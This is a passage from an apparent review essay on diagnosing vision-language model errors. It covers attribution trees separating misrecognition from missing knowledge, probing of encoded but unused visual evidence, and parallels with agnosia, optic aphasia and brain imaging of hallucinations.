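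Post-training can also improve how a model uses what it represents. Laubrock asked the same six models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. In the base models, probes separated true from false statements perfectly. But the base version of Apertus ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones, with a d′ of −0.88, and almost always answered "False". After post-training, its d′ reached the maximum of 4.54. OLMo 2 improved from 0.80 to 3.10. The base models may have been judging whether the city and country belong together and ignoring the "not".

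To find where the change took place, Laubrock copied internal states from one version of a model into the other while both processed the same prompt. He tested the authorship question this way in OLMo 2 and Apertus. From the middle layers onward, the change transferred when he copied the states at the words after the text, where the prompt asks for an answer, but not when he copied the states at the text itself. This is good evidence that post-training changed how these models read out the information, though it may also have changed the information itself. In earlier layers, copying the states at the text did have an effect in some cases. For negated statements in OLMo 2, copying the states at the statement alone transferred up to 82% of the improvement, so post-training had also changed how the model represented those statements.

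Suggestion also affected the models, somewhat as it did the students who were told how many faces to expect. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by an AI. The hint mainly changed c, as the theory predicts, but by the wrong amount. An ideal observer would shift the log-odds of its answer by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six post-trained models overreacted to the hint, shifting by 3.67 to 10.93.

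Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news articles. Adding the examples raised d′ on the newspaper segments from −0.06 to 2.18 but lowered it on the chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58, although probes could still separate human from AI messages about as well as before. The features that mark a news article as AI-written tend to mark a chat message as human-written, and the model had learned to rely on them in both.

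## Separating failure to recognise from failure to know

Signal detection suits questions about whether something is present, but many questions about images also require a fact that isn't in the image. Suppose a user photographs a moth, asks a vision-language model where the insect is native to and gets the wrong continent. The model may have mistaken the moth for another species, or it may have recognised the species and given a wrong fact about it. A sharper photograph could help only in the first case.

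### The attribution tree

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, sort such errors with a fixed sequence of tests called an attribution tree. They began with 6,300 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 4,400 about plants and animals. They tested four open-weight models: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

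Vo and colleagues first dropped yes/no and either/or questions. They then replaced each image with a white canvas and, like Asadi and colleagues, removed every question that any of the models still answered correctly. This left 4,863 questions about celebrities and similar subjects, and 2,116 about species.

The testers next check recognition with yes/no questions, because answers to "What is this?" are hard to grade. "A moth" is true, for example, but may not be specific enough. To pass, the model must answer yes to the true name and no to three false ones picked at random from the same group, such as other insects. A model that always answers yes fails, and one that answers at random has a 1 in 16 chance of passing.

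The testers then degrade the images that passed in four increasingly severe steps, using blur, noise, compression and lower resolution. After each step they repeat the question with the true name. The first version of an image that the model no longer recognises becomes a new test item. The testers discard some of these items so that their number matches the number of entities the model failed to recognise in clear images.

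Then they ask the original question about each clear image that passed the check. If the answer is wrong, they ask again with the same image but name the entity, so "What year was this actor born?" becomes "What year was Tom Cruise born?"

One of their examples is a photograph of a pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia. A model answers that the insect comes from the East Coast of North America, but answers yes when asked whether it is a pale tussock moth. If it also rejects the names of three other insects, it passes the recognition check, and the testers ask where the pale tussock moth is native to. They label the error an "unrecallable fact" if the model answers correctly this time, and an "unknown fact" if it is wrong again. If the model had rejected the true name or accepted a false one, they would have labelled the error "unknown entity" without asking this last question.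 A blurred copy of the same photograph can enter the data separately as a "visual-evidence failure".

The table gives the rule for each label and the range of results across the four models. The shares exclude visual-evidence failures because the testers created those themselves.

| Label | Rule | Species | Celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | Fails the recognition check on the clear image | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
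| Visual-evidence failure | Passes on the clear image, fails on a degraded one | – | – |
| Success | Passes the check and answers correctly | At most 20.8% | At most 34.9% |
| Unrecallable fact | Passes, answers wrongly, then correctly with the name | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Unknown fact | Passes, then answers wrongly both times | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

Most errors therefore came after the model had passed the recognition check. The low success rates are partly due to the white-canvas filter. All four models are also small, and larger ones probably store more facts about moths.

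### Predicting the failure and repairing it

Vo and colleagues also trained probes to predict each decision from a model's internal activity before it generates an answer. They scored the probes by the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect probe scores 100, and random guessing scores about the percentage of items in the target class. The scores are averages over the four models.

| Decision | Best probe | Random guessing |
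|---|---|---|
| Entity recognised or not | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Visual-evidence failure or unknown entity | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Right or wrong answer after recognition | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Unknown or unrecallable fact | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The probe that scored 97.0 may only be detecting blur, because every visual-evidence failure is a degraded image and every unknown entity is a clear one. The last score is barely better than guessing, so the probes can hardly tell a fact that a model lacks from one it would produce if given the name.

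GPT-5 then applied a repair to each question based on the predicted failure. It generated a clearer picture for a visual-evidence failure, and named and briefly described an unknown entity. For a fact the tested model could not recall, it rewrote the question to include the name that model had given the entity. For an unknown fact, it supplied one to three relevant facts. When the tested model answered again, accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points, for example from 6.3% to 45.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B on species.

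These gains are weak evidence that the labels are right. In most cases the largest share came from supplying facts, and a relevant fact from a stronger model often contains the answer. Vo and colleagues compared the repaired answers only with the originals, so they can't show that matching the repair to the diagnosis works better than giving every question the same help.

In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on a different task. They gave models a higher-resolution image or room for step-by-step reasoning, depending on which stage had failed in a diagnostic test. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 72.0% of a set of geometry problems this way, compared with 63.7% when they assigned the same mix of help at random and 56.0% when they swapped the two kinds. The diagnosis relied on the answer key, which isn't available in ordinary use, but the result suggests that finding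 the faulty stage is useful.

### What the labels leave open

A model may pass the recognition check with only rough recognition. If it can tell only that the insect is some kind of pale, hairy moth, it can still accept "pale tussock moth" and reject a grasshopper, a beetle and an ant. If it then gets the continent wrong but answers correctly once given the name, the error will be labelled "unrecallable fact", although the model had failed to identify the species. Using closely related moths as the false names would make the check stricter.

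Asking again with the entity named doesn't cleanly separate a fact the model lacks from one it failed to recall. A model guessing between two continents may pick the right one the second time by luck. Repeating the original question as well would show how often its answer changes without the name. Two wrong answers don't prove that the model lacks the fact, since a different wording might still bring it out.

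Vo and colleagues acknowledge that the degradation is artificial. Real photographs more often fail because they are dark or badly cropped, or because something blocks the view. Response bias is also a problem because the testers repeat only the true-name question after degrading the image. A model that becomes more likely to answer "no" when an image is poor will seem to have stopped recognising the entity, while one that answers "yes" to any name will seem to still recognise it.

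Even "unknown entity" doesn't mean the model misread the image. In another of Vo and colleagues' examples, a model takes Mukden Palace in Shenyang for the Forbidden City in Beijing. It may have missed some detail of the buildings, or registered every detail but never learned which palace they belong to. The answer is a perceptual error in both cases, but more accurate vision would fix only the first.

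### Naming the entity as a test

The last step of the tree comes from Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*. They asked five models to name the subject of each image and kept only the subjects that a model named correctly. They then asked the same factual questions about each subject, identifying it either by name or by image. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% correctly from names and 27.6% from images. Qwen2-VL had the smallest gap, with 47.6% correct from names and 43.3% from images.

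When Cohen and colleagues asked a model to name a pictured person's spouse or parent, a common mistake was to give the pictured person's own name. The model had evidently recognised the person but failed to connect them to the requested fact. Sometimes the image helped, for example when a French national team shirt indicated a player's native language.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, found that 11 of 14 models were less accurate when working from images than from names, although the smallest gaps, 2 or 3 points on 1,000 questions, could be due to chance. They propose that a language model retrieves facts about a named thing in its early layers, while the worst-affected models identify a pictured thing only in later layers. If so, having the model write the name before answering should help, because it can then process the name like any other.

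Step-by-step reasoning helped in most cases. It raised Pixtral-Large's accuracy on images from 56% to 71%, close to the 72% its text-only counterpart reached with the same kind of prompt. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much smaller and older model, didn't benefit.

### How often recognition is at fault

Models that reason before answering may therefore have less trouble recalling facts about what they recognise. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B) on 1,257 questions. On average, 76.3% of their errors involved mistaking the entity in the image for another. Given the entity's name instead of the image, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly.

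In Vo and colleagues' data, by contrast, unknown entities account for at most about 35% of any model's errors. The newer models' reasoning may explain part of the difference, but the tests also differ. Min and colleagues' models had to work out the identity unaided, whereas Vo and colleagues' models only had to confirm a name, which is easier. Vo and colleagues' questions probably also required harder facts, such as the height range of a cherry tree. The measured rate of recognition failure therefore depends on the models, the questions and the recognition test.

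Another reason for caution is that Min and colleagues used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to judge from each wrong answer and its reasoning whether misrecognition was involved. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Thinking*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 in a similar way and attributed 86.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers on visual maths to perception. This seems inconsistent with Ding and colleagues' results for the same model. With step-by-step reasoning, it solved 72.5% of their geometry problems from the figure and 75.9% from a text version. If misread figures caused most of the errors, replacing the figure with text should have helped much more.

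The two studies used different sets of problems, which may account for some of the conflict. But a judge that finds an early mistake about the figure may also attribute a wrong answer to that mistake when the answer would have been wrong anyway. Wu and colleagues use a better test to select training data. They keep a question only if the model gets it wrong from the image and right from a written caption. Min and colleagues' 84.9% is more convincing than their 76.3% because it also comes from changing the input and measuring the effect.

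Min and colleagues also show that "unknown entity" can be too strong a label. They took questions that a model answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, so it could recognise the entity at least occasionally. They then inserted a sentence into a failed attempt, just before the model first proposed a wrong name. A distinctive detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in paintings, raised the rate of correct identification by 13.3 points, compared with 2.1 points for a general description of the image.

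The experiment used only details from which another model could name the entity without seeing the picture. It therefore shows that the models could identify Saint Peter from the keys once the text mentioned them. It suggests that their difficulty was in noticing the keys or realising that they mattered.

In *Beyond Entity Recognition*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a question concerned people or things in the supplied image, giving the models their names raised accuracy by about 39 percentage points on average. When the answer was a visual fact from another image, such as what a person wore at a particular event, names added only about 1 point. GPT-5.4's accuracy on these questions rose from 56.6% to 57.7% with the name, and to 85.6% with the relevant image. A model that still fails when given the name may therefore lack knowledge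 of how something looked.

Part of the 39-point gain may reflect fewer refusals rather than better recognition. Some of the images come from a collection of celebrity photographs, and OpenAI has trained some of its models to decline to identify people from their faces. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the two kinds of question about the supplied image rose from 24% and 32% without names to 77% and 82% with them, and some of its failures without names could have been refusals.

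### Right answers built on misperception

Vo and colleagues' tree classifies every correct answer as a success, but a model can misread an image and still answer correctly. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) gave several models 150 diagrams from IQ-style tests. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, which got 41% of the reasoning questions right. Kanade and Ganu checked its written reasoning by hand and found errors about the diagram in 29% of the correct answers, or about 18 out of 62. Puzzles like these are usually multiple choice with only a few options, so some of the 18 were probably lucky guesses. The written reasoning may also differ from how the model arrived at its answer.

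Ding and colleagues ask the model to draw a box around every instance of the object in question, so that they don't have to rely on its written reasoning. They class a correct answer with wrong boxes as "right without seeing". On questions about whether an object was present, 10.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers and 35.5% of InternVL3.5-8B's fell into this class. On questions about small objects in large images, the figures were 36.6% and 52.4%.

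Those figures are probably too high, because a model can see an object without being able to draw an accurate box around it. InternVL drew a correct box for only 0.5% of the small objects, yet it answered 52.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.1% without the images. It must have got some information from the images.

The boxes also reveal the opposite problem, in which a model detects what is in the image but gives an answer that doesn't match it. Ding and colleagues showed Qwen pictures of familiar things with an altered detail, such as a pig with the wrong number of legs, and asked it to count. In 26.5% of cases, Qwen drew the right number of boxes but gave the wrong count. When its boxes differed between the original picture and the altered one, its answer changed only 10.9% of the time. That rose to 60.9% when the researchers put the boxes in the prompt before the question.

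This kind of error would mislead a tester who only removes the image. Replacing the pictures with a grey rectangle changed 94.6% of Qwen's answers, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model was answering from what the pictures showed. The models gave the usual count for most of the altered items when they had a picture, but rarely without one. The picture of the pig had prompted the usual answer for pigs, regardless of how many legs it showed.

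### Agnosia and optic aphasia

Neurologists face a similar problem when a patient looks at a fork and can't name it. The patient may not perceive its shape properly, may perceive the shape without recognising it as a fork, or may recognise it but be unable to find the word. The patient may also have forgotten what forks are.

*Assessing higher-order visual functions* defines visual agnosia as a failure to recognise things by sight despite adequate eyesight, language and general mental ability. In apperceptive agnosia, the person has trouble analysing what an object looks like. In associative agnosia, the person perceives the object well enough, but seeing it doesn't bring back what they know about it.

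Optic aphasia is a failure to name things that the person sees and recognises. Veronelli, Bonandrini and colleagues (2024) recount in *Clinical and structural disconnectome evaluation in a case of optic aphasia* that Carl Samuel Freund introduced the term for patients who could identify objects by sight but had trouble naming them. They could name the same objects after handling them, and some could mime their use. Heinrich Lissauer described associative agnosia a year later.

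Clinicians separate these conditions by using the same objects in several tasks. The table shows the textbook patterns of results, along with the pattern for someone who has lost the knowledge itself.

| Condition | Copy or match a drawing | Show its use after seeing it | Name it by sight | Name it by touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apperceptive agnosia | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Associative agnosia | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
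| Optic aphasia | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Loss of knowledge | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Letting the patient touch the object serves the same purpose as naming the entity in Vo and colleagues' tree, because both bypass the suspected fault. A patient who can name a fork by touch knows the word and what a fork is, so the difficulty must involve sight.

Copying and matching tasks test perception without requiring knowledge of the object. According to *Visual Dysfunction in Posterior Cortical Atrophy*, failure on these tasks demonstrates apperceptive agnosia, the form that predominates in this degenerative disease of the back of the brain. Success is harder to interpret, because someone who copies a drawing slowly, line by line, may produce a good likeness without seeing the object as a whole.

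Miming can also make a patient's recognition look better than it is. A patient who lifts an imaginary fork to the mouth might do the same for a spoon, just as a model that accepts "pale tussock moth" might accept the name of a similar moth. If the patient can't tell a fork from a spoon by sight, the problem goes beyond finding the word and may be associative agnosia.

Real patients often fit these categories poorly. Rodrigues, Adda and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive deficits associated with optic aphasia*, describe a 52-year-old with optic aphasia after a stroke who also had impaired memory for events. *Differentiation of Types of Visual Agnosia Using EEG* notes growing recognition that agnosia can arise at any of the many steps of visual processing. On that view, "apperceptive" and "associative" each cover several faults.

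*Static Visual Agnosia Following Awake Resection of a Left Frontal Low-Grade Glioma* reports a case that does not fit the division neatly. After brain surgery, a patient had great difficulty recognising still pictures of objects and people, but did better with moving images and real objects. The report classes this as associative agnosia because basic vision was relatively intact and the patient could still reach the relevant knowledge through other senses. But if movement and depth help, the patient may not have perceived still pictures well enough to recognise them.

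A similar dispute concerns the boundary between recognition and knowledge. *Modality-Specific and Multimodal ‘Associative’ Forms of Face and Voice Recognition Disorders* examines whether people with the associative form of face blindness have trouble only with faces or have lost knowledge about people more widely. Clinicians can't tell by testing faces alone, so they also have to test voices. A patient who recognises a friend's voice but not the friend's face still has the knowledge, while one who fails with the face, the voice and the name has probably lost it.

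## Checking whether the missed information was encoded

Clinicians have to infer from behaviour whether a patient can't see a fork properly or can't recognise it. Researchers who study a vision-language model can also examine its internal activity. Suppose the model is given a photograph of a red traffic light and answers that the light is green. The vision encoder may have missed the colour, or it may have encoded red and the language model may not have used that information. A better encoder would help only in the first case.

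The answer alone doesn't show which of these explanations is correct, and neither does retesting. If the model answers correctly when the traffic light is enlarged, the larger image may have supplied evidence that the encoder had missed, or strengthened evidence that was already encoded but too weak to affect the answer.

### How a probe works

As a model processes an image, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every patch. To find out whether those numbers carry the colour of traffic lights, a researcher records them for many photographs, labels each photograph red, yellow or green, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the numbers. The model itself doesn't change. If the probe does much better than chance on new photographs, the numbers contain information about the colour.

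Researchers usually keep the probe simple, so that it can only weight the numbers and add them up, because a powerful classifier might compute the colour itself through many steps, as it could from the raw photograph.

*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared probes at two points in several models with the models' written answers. The table gives the percentage correct for LLaVA-1.5-7B, now an old model. Guessing would get about 7% right for breeds and species, and 25% for counting and positions.

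| Task | Probe on the vision encoder | Probe after the connection module | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 98.0 | 97.5 | 93.6 |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1 | 88.0 | 27.3 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2 | 51.0 | 63.0 |

For breeds and species, the encoder evidently captures far more information than the model's answers reflect. But the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples of the same breeds and species. The model had to connect the image to the names by itself, and only 0.17% of its fine-tuning data concerned dog breeds. Chandhok and colleagues also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels to check that a probe wasn't just memorising its examples. That control is sensible, but it doesn't remove the probe's advantage of being trained on the categories it was tested on.

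In the last row of the table, the probe missed information about position that the encoder had captured. LLaVA answered the position questions more accurately than the probe did, and it must have got the positions from the encoder, because a text-only language model did no better than chance. Chandhok and colleagues averaged the encoder's output over the whole image before training the probe, which tends to lose information about where things are. This is a likelier reason for at least part of the result than their conclusion that the encoder is weak at spatial relations.

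### The two probes in VELens

Probes can thus find too much or too little, so any count of errors based on them may be too high or too low. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, therefore calculate bounds on the true share of errors in which a model encoded the evidence but didn't use it. Their probe, VELens (Visual Evidence Lens), applies to questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" They tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 6,074 photographs in which annotators had marked the objects and listed their colours, materials and shapes.

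VELens takes the last step of the language model, which turns internal activity into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and applies it to each image patch at every layer. This technique is called the logit lens. For a patch that shows the traffic light, "red" may score higher than "green". For each patch and layer, VELens calculates the share of competing words that score lower than the right one. If "red" scores higher than nine of the ten other colours, the result is 0.9.

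The attribute probe compares the correct colour, material or shape with the alternatives, using only patches inside the object's outline. It averages the results within each layer, then uses a simple statistical formula to combine the layers into a yes or no. Veikherman and colleagues fitted the formula to attributes that annotators had marked as present or absent. They trained the object probe, which compares the object's name with the entire vocabulary, to tell patches inside the outline from those outside. The evidence counts as encoded only if both probes detect it.

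On photographs not used in training, the attribute probe outperformed the alternatives that Veikherman and colleagues tried. For objects, a probe based on attention (how strongly the model links the object's name to each image patch) outperformed VELens's own object probe. Together, the best two probes reached an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, where chance is 0.5.

### Bounding the share of unused evidence

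Let μ be the share of errors in which the model encoded the evidence but didn't use it. The simplest estimate of μ is the share of errors in which the probes detect the evidence. To allow for mistakes by the probes, Veikherman and colleagues also run them on two altered copies of each image. In one copy, they make the object more salient by blurring everything around it, and in the other, they make it less salient by covering it with noise.

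Suppose the probes find evidence in 70% of errors with the original images and in 90% after highlighting, and find none in 75% after masking. Veikherman and colleagues assume that when the evidence is truly missing from the model, the probes report none at least as often as they do after masking. In the example, they would therefore report none in at least 75% of such errors, which make up a share 1 − μ of the total. The probes reported none in 30% of all errors, so

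0.30 ≥ 0.75 × (1 − μ), which gives μ ≥ 0.60.

They also assume that when the evidence is there, the probes find it at least as often as they do after highlighting. Then

0.70 ≥ 0.90 × μ, which gives μ ≤ 0.78.

The share of errors with encoded but unused evidence therefore lies between 60% and 78%. In general,

1 − N/N₋ ≤ μ ≤ D/D₊

where D and D₊ are the shares of errors in which the probes detect evidence in the original and highlighted images, and N and N₋ are the shares in which they detect none in the original and masked images.

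Veikherman and colleagues estimate from the real data that 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's involved evidence that the model had encoded but not used. The lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The upper bound is much less informative because highlighting made little difference. In LLaVA's errors, it raised detection only from 86.5% to 88.8%. By the formula, that would put the upper bound at about 97%.

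The lower bounds are the important result, and they depend on the assumption about missing evidence. Veikherman and colleagues argue that missing evidence should be at least as hard to detect as evidence under noise, which may still partly show through. They also chose fairly mild noise, which gives lower, more cautious bounds than heavy noise would.

But the assumption could fail if the probes rely on indirect cues. Suppose the encoder registers a table but not what it is made of. Many tables are wooden, so the attribute probe may report evidence of wood anyway. Noise over the table could hide both the grain and the fact that it is a table, so the probe might make this mistake less often on the noisy image than on the original. If the probes in the example reported no evidence in only half of the errors where there was none, the true share could be as low as 40%, below the supposed minimum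 of 60%.

Veikherman and colleagues also tried to make the models use the evidence. They increased the attention from the prompt's words to the object's patches, multiplying its weight by about seven before the model rescaled all the attention weights. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the other errors, but it also made almost 5% of the correct answers wrong.

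The difference supports the diagnosis, though errors with detectable evidence may also be easier to correct for other reasons, such as a larger or clearer object. The probes may have missed some usable evidence, or some corrections may have been lucky, which would explain the 12%. Directing attention to the right place is often not enough, since three quarters of the errors with detected evidence remained.

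### Reading points from a chart

Charts allow a stricter test, because an experimenter can place the points at random and know every coordinate. For *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues made 768 scatter plots with 1 to 16 coloured shapes. They asked Llama 3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B to count the shapes, give their positions and do simple calculations with them. All three models always counted one shape correctly and never counted 16 correctly.

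Probes on each vision encoder identified the positions of the shapes with 100% accuracy. The researchers tested the probes on combinations of horizontal and vertical position that weren't in the training data, so the probes couldn't have succeeded by memorising locations. But when the models were asked to list the coordinates, Llama's accuracy fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on crowded ones. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy also fell to 20%, while InternVL3's stayed close to perfect.

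Tartaglini and colleagues then put the correct coordinates in the text. Llama and LLaVA-OneVision did much better, which suggests that they had failed to extract the positions from the image but could handle much of the arithmetic. Providing the coordinates made all three models worse at judgements about a whole cloud of points, such as how strongly two quantities were correlated, so a long list of numbers is apparently a poor substitute for a picture in those tasks.

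They also checked whether the models' answers depended on the encoder's activity for the image patches containing the shapes. Using a method called activation patching, they ran a model on two plots and copied the activity for a shape's patches from one run into the other. In the earliest layer, this always switched the answer to the one for the other plot, as expected, because it amounts to replacing that part of the picture. In later layers it worked less often, since information about the shape had spread to other patches. So the answers depend on this activity, but the experiment doesn't show that the language model reads the coordinates from it the same way the probe does.

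### Blurring the relevant detail

In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Genpei Zhang (2026) tested whether models' answers respond to changes in the relevant part of an image. For a question about a spoon, for example, software located and blurred the spoon, and Zhang measured how much the model's next-token probabilities shifted. Zhang tested six models, five with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with 32 billion. The probabilities barely moved for 40–97% of the questions, depending on the model and the benchmark.

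For 83 such questions, probes on the models' encoders distinguished blurred images from clear ones 72–79% of the time, while the models' top answer changed in only 2–11% of cases. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 66–71 percentage points between the encoder and the output. This gap is hard to interpret because random guessing by the probe would be right half the time, which would already produce a large gap. In addition, the 83 questions were selected because one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, had hardly reacted to the blur.

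More importantly, a model can encode a blur without needing to change its answer. For example, a blurred spoon may still be recognisable as a spoon. On one test of whether objects were present, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of the questions where blurring had the least effect and on none of those where it had the most. On another test, of simple visual details, it was wrong on 15% of the questions where blurring had the least effect and 25% of those where it had the most. An unchanged answer is therefore a reason to look more closely at a question, but not evidence of an error.

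### Comparing two images

*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhaoning Zhang, 2026) found that the same model can lose information at different points in different tasks. The model was shown a marked item in one image and had to choose its match from four candidates in a second image. In one task, the match was an exact copy of a marked squiggle. In another, it was the corresponding part of a different object of the same type, such as the same ear on another cat.

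With the squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time. A probe on the activity at the position where the model writes its answer was correct 64% of the time, so the result of the comparison had reached that point. A bias toward certain answer letters, like the bias toward "no" in other models, could explain at most part of the gap, because the probe was still 21 points ahead after the model's outputs were adjusted for it.

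With corresponding parts, the model was right 44% of the time, and the probe at the answer position did no better. Comparing the relevant patches directly did 16 points better than that probe, so those patches held information that never reached the answer. Zhang then trained only 32 of the model's attention heads, small components that let one part of the input draw on another, and accuracy on new pairs rose from 43% to 71%. Training the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised it to 68%, so most of the gain didn't depend on finding the right heads.

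### When a probe reads a guess instead of the image

A probe may succeed without using any information the model got from the image. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was in relation to another, and trained probes to predict the answer from the model's internal activity. They then repeated the questions with a plain grey image. The table gives the percentages correct, and guessing would get 50%.

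| Direction | Probe | Model's answer with the image | Model's answer with a grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 85 | 82 | 49 |
| Above or below | 94 | 59 | 60 |
| In front or behind | 77 | 31 | 45 |

The probe did best on "above" and "below", where the model's answers didn't depend on the image. Liao and colleagues raised accuracy from 59% to 79% by amplifying the relevant internal signal, but the same change helped almost as much with the grey image. The model had a strong tendency to answer "above", and the intervention had evidently adjusted its guesses rather than recovered something it had seen but not used.

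They conclude that the probe was reading this tendency too. That can't be the whole explanation, because a fixed preference for "above" would not predict the right answer 94% of the time. The probe must also have used something that varied between questions, which could be the names of the objects (a lamp is usually above a table) or visual information that the model didn't use. Testing the probe on grey images would help to tell which.

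For "in front" and "behind", the model did worse with the image than without it, so it was using information from the image but reversing it. Liao and colleagues found broadly the same three patterns across 14 open-weight models, though the reversal appeared mainly in larger ones.

The other studies guard against this problem to different degrees. Zhaoning Zhang replaced both images with grey ones, and the probe's accuracy fell to at most 31.5%, close to the 25% expected by chance. Tartaglini and colleagues placed their points at random, so the wording of the question couldn't reveal the coordinates. In VELens, the models process the image patches before the question, so the attribute probe can't pick up hints from the question's wording. It could still guess a typical colour or material from the kind of object.

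### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Visual information that is really encoded may still be in a form the model never uses, even when it answers correctly. If so, finding that information when the model makes an error would do little to explain the error.

To test this, Zhaoning Zhang removed the part of the internal activity that the probe read at the answer position, or amplified it two or four times. In Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, none of these edits changed accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, which was no more than similar edits in random directions did. This was also true for a task that Qwen did well, matching points between two images of the same scene, which it got right 77% of the time. The model clearly had the information it needed for that task, but it didn't depend on the signal the probe had found.

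*Encoded but Disconnected* (Genpei Zhang, 2026) makes a larger claim about LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The paper reports that in 68–91% of their errors on POPE, the yes/no test about objects, the correct answer was the top-ranked word in at least one middle layer. Replacing a layer's state with one from another question almost never corrected the answer. Zhang concludes that the models encode the right answer in these layers but don't use it.

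A middle layer favoured the correct "yes" in 95–100% of cases where the model wrongly answered "no", but favoured the correct "no" in fewer than 5% of cases where it wrongly answered "yes". A general lean towards "yes" in the middle layers would produce this pattern without any evidence from the image, so both results are weaker evidence than they look.

The replacement test has a different flaw. Zhang always took the new state from a question with the opposite correct answer. If a model wrongly said there was no dog, the replacement came from a question to which it had correctly answered "no". Such a state would probably reinforce the "no", whether or not the model uses the information in that layer.

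VELens faces the same objection, which its attention experiment partly answers. If the model couldn't use the information in the object's patches, increasing its attention to them shouldn't have corrected twice as many errors where the probes found evidence. But the experiment can't show that the same information would have produced the right answer for the remaining errors.

### Brain recordings during hallucinations

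Brain scans of people are similarly hard to interpret. When someone reports seeing a face that isn't there, a scan can show whether the brain areas that respond to real faces are active. In symptom-capture studies, researchers scan people who hallucinate often and compare periods with and without a hallucination.

ffytche, Howard and colleagues (1998), in *The anatomy of conscious vision*, did this with people who had Charles Bonnet syndrome. During hallucinations, activity rose in visual areas on the underside of the brain, and its location matched what the person saw. Hallucinations of colour, for example, went with activity in an area that specialises in colour. People with this syndrome generally know that their visions are unreal, so a false belief is an unlikely explanation. But activity in these areas was also unusually high between hallucinations, so a raised level doesn't by itself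 show that someone is seeing something.

Dierks, Linden and colleagues scanned three people with schizophrenia who signalled when their hallucinated voices started and stopped (*Activation of Heschl's gyrus during auditory hallucinations*, 1999). During the voices, activity rose in the primary auditory cortex, where signals from the ears first reach the cortex. But listening for a voice and signalling its arrival can themselves change brain activity. Shergill, Brammer and colleagues avoided this by scanning patients at intervals and asking afterwards whether they had just heard a voice (*Mapping auditory hallucinations in schizophrenia using functional magnetic resonance imaging*, 2000). They also found activity in the temporal lobe, which contains the auditory cortex, but as part of a much wider network.

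Larger reviews provide less support for an explanation based on hearing alone. *Cortical activations during auditory verbal hallucinations in schizophrenia* (Jardri, Pouchet and colleagues, 2011) pooled ten studies with 68 patients. The most consistent activity was in areas involved in producing and perceiving speech, and in the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory. *Quantitative meta-analysis on state and trait aspects of auditory verbal hallucinations in schizophrenia* (Kühn and Gallinat, 2012) found that hearing voices was mainly associated with activity in speech-production areas, including Broca's area. This fits the account of voices as misattributed inner speech.

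Activity in sensory cortex supports a perceptual account, because we would expect it if the person really has an experience like seeing or hearing. It is harder to explain if they are only reporting a belief or trying to please the experimenter. As with the scans of conditioned hallucinations, this activity isn't proof, because imagery can activate the same areas, although some brain signals differ between imagery and perception. The scans also track changes in blood flow, which lag behind brain activity by several seconds, so they can't easily show whether a hallucination began in sensory cortex or in areas for memory or speech.

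Electrical stimulation provides better evidence about cause. Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, stimulated the underside of the temporal lobe in a patient with epilepsy who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. Stimulating sites that respond to faces made the patient see parts of a face on ordinary objects, such as a box or a ball, and stimulating sites that respond to colour produced rainbows. Activity in these areas can therefore change what a person sees, even when the activity doesn't come from the eyes. But the experimenters supplied that activity, so the study doesn't show what produces it in a spontaneous hallucination.

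## Separating missing knowledge from knowledge not retrieved

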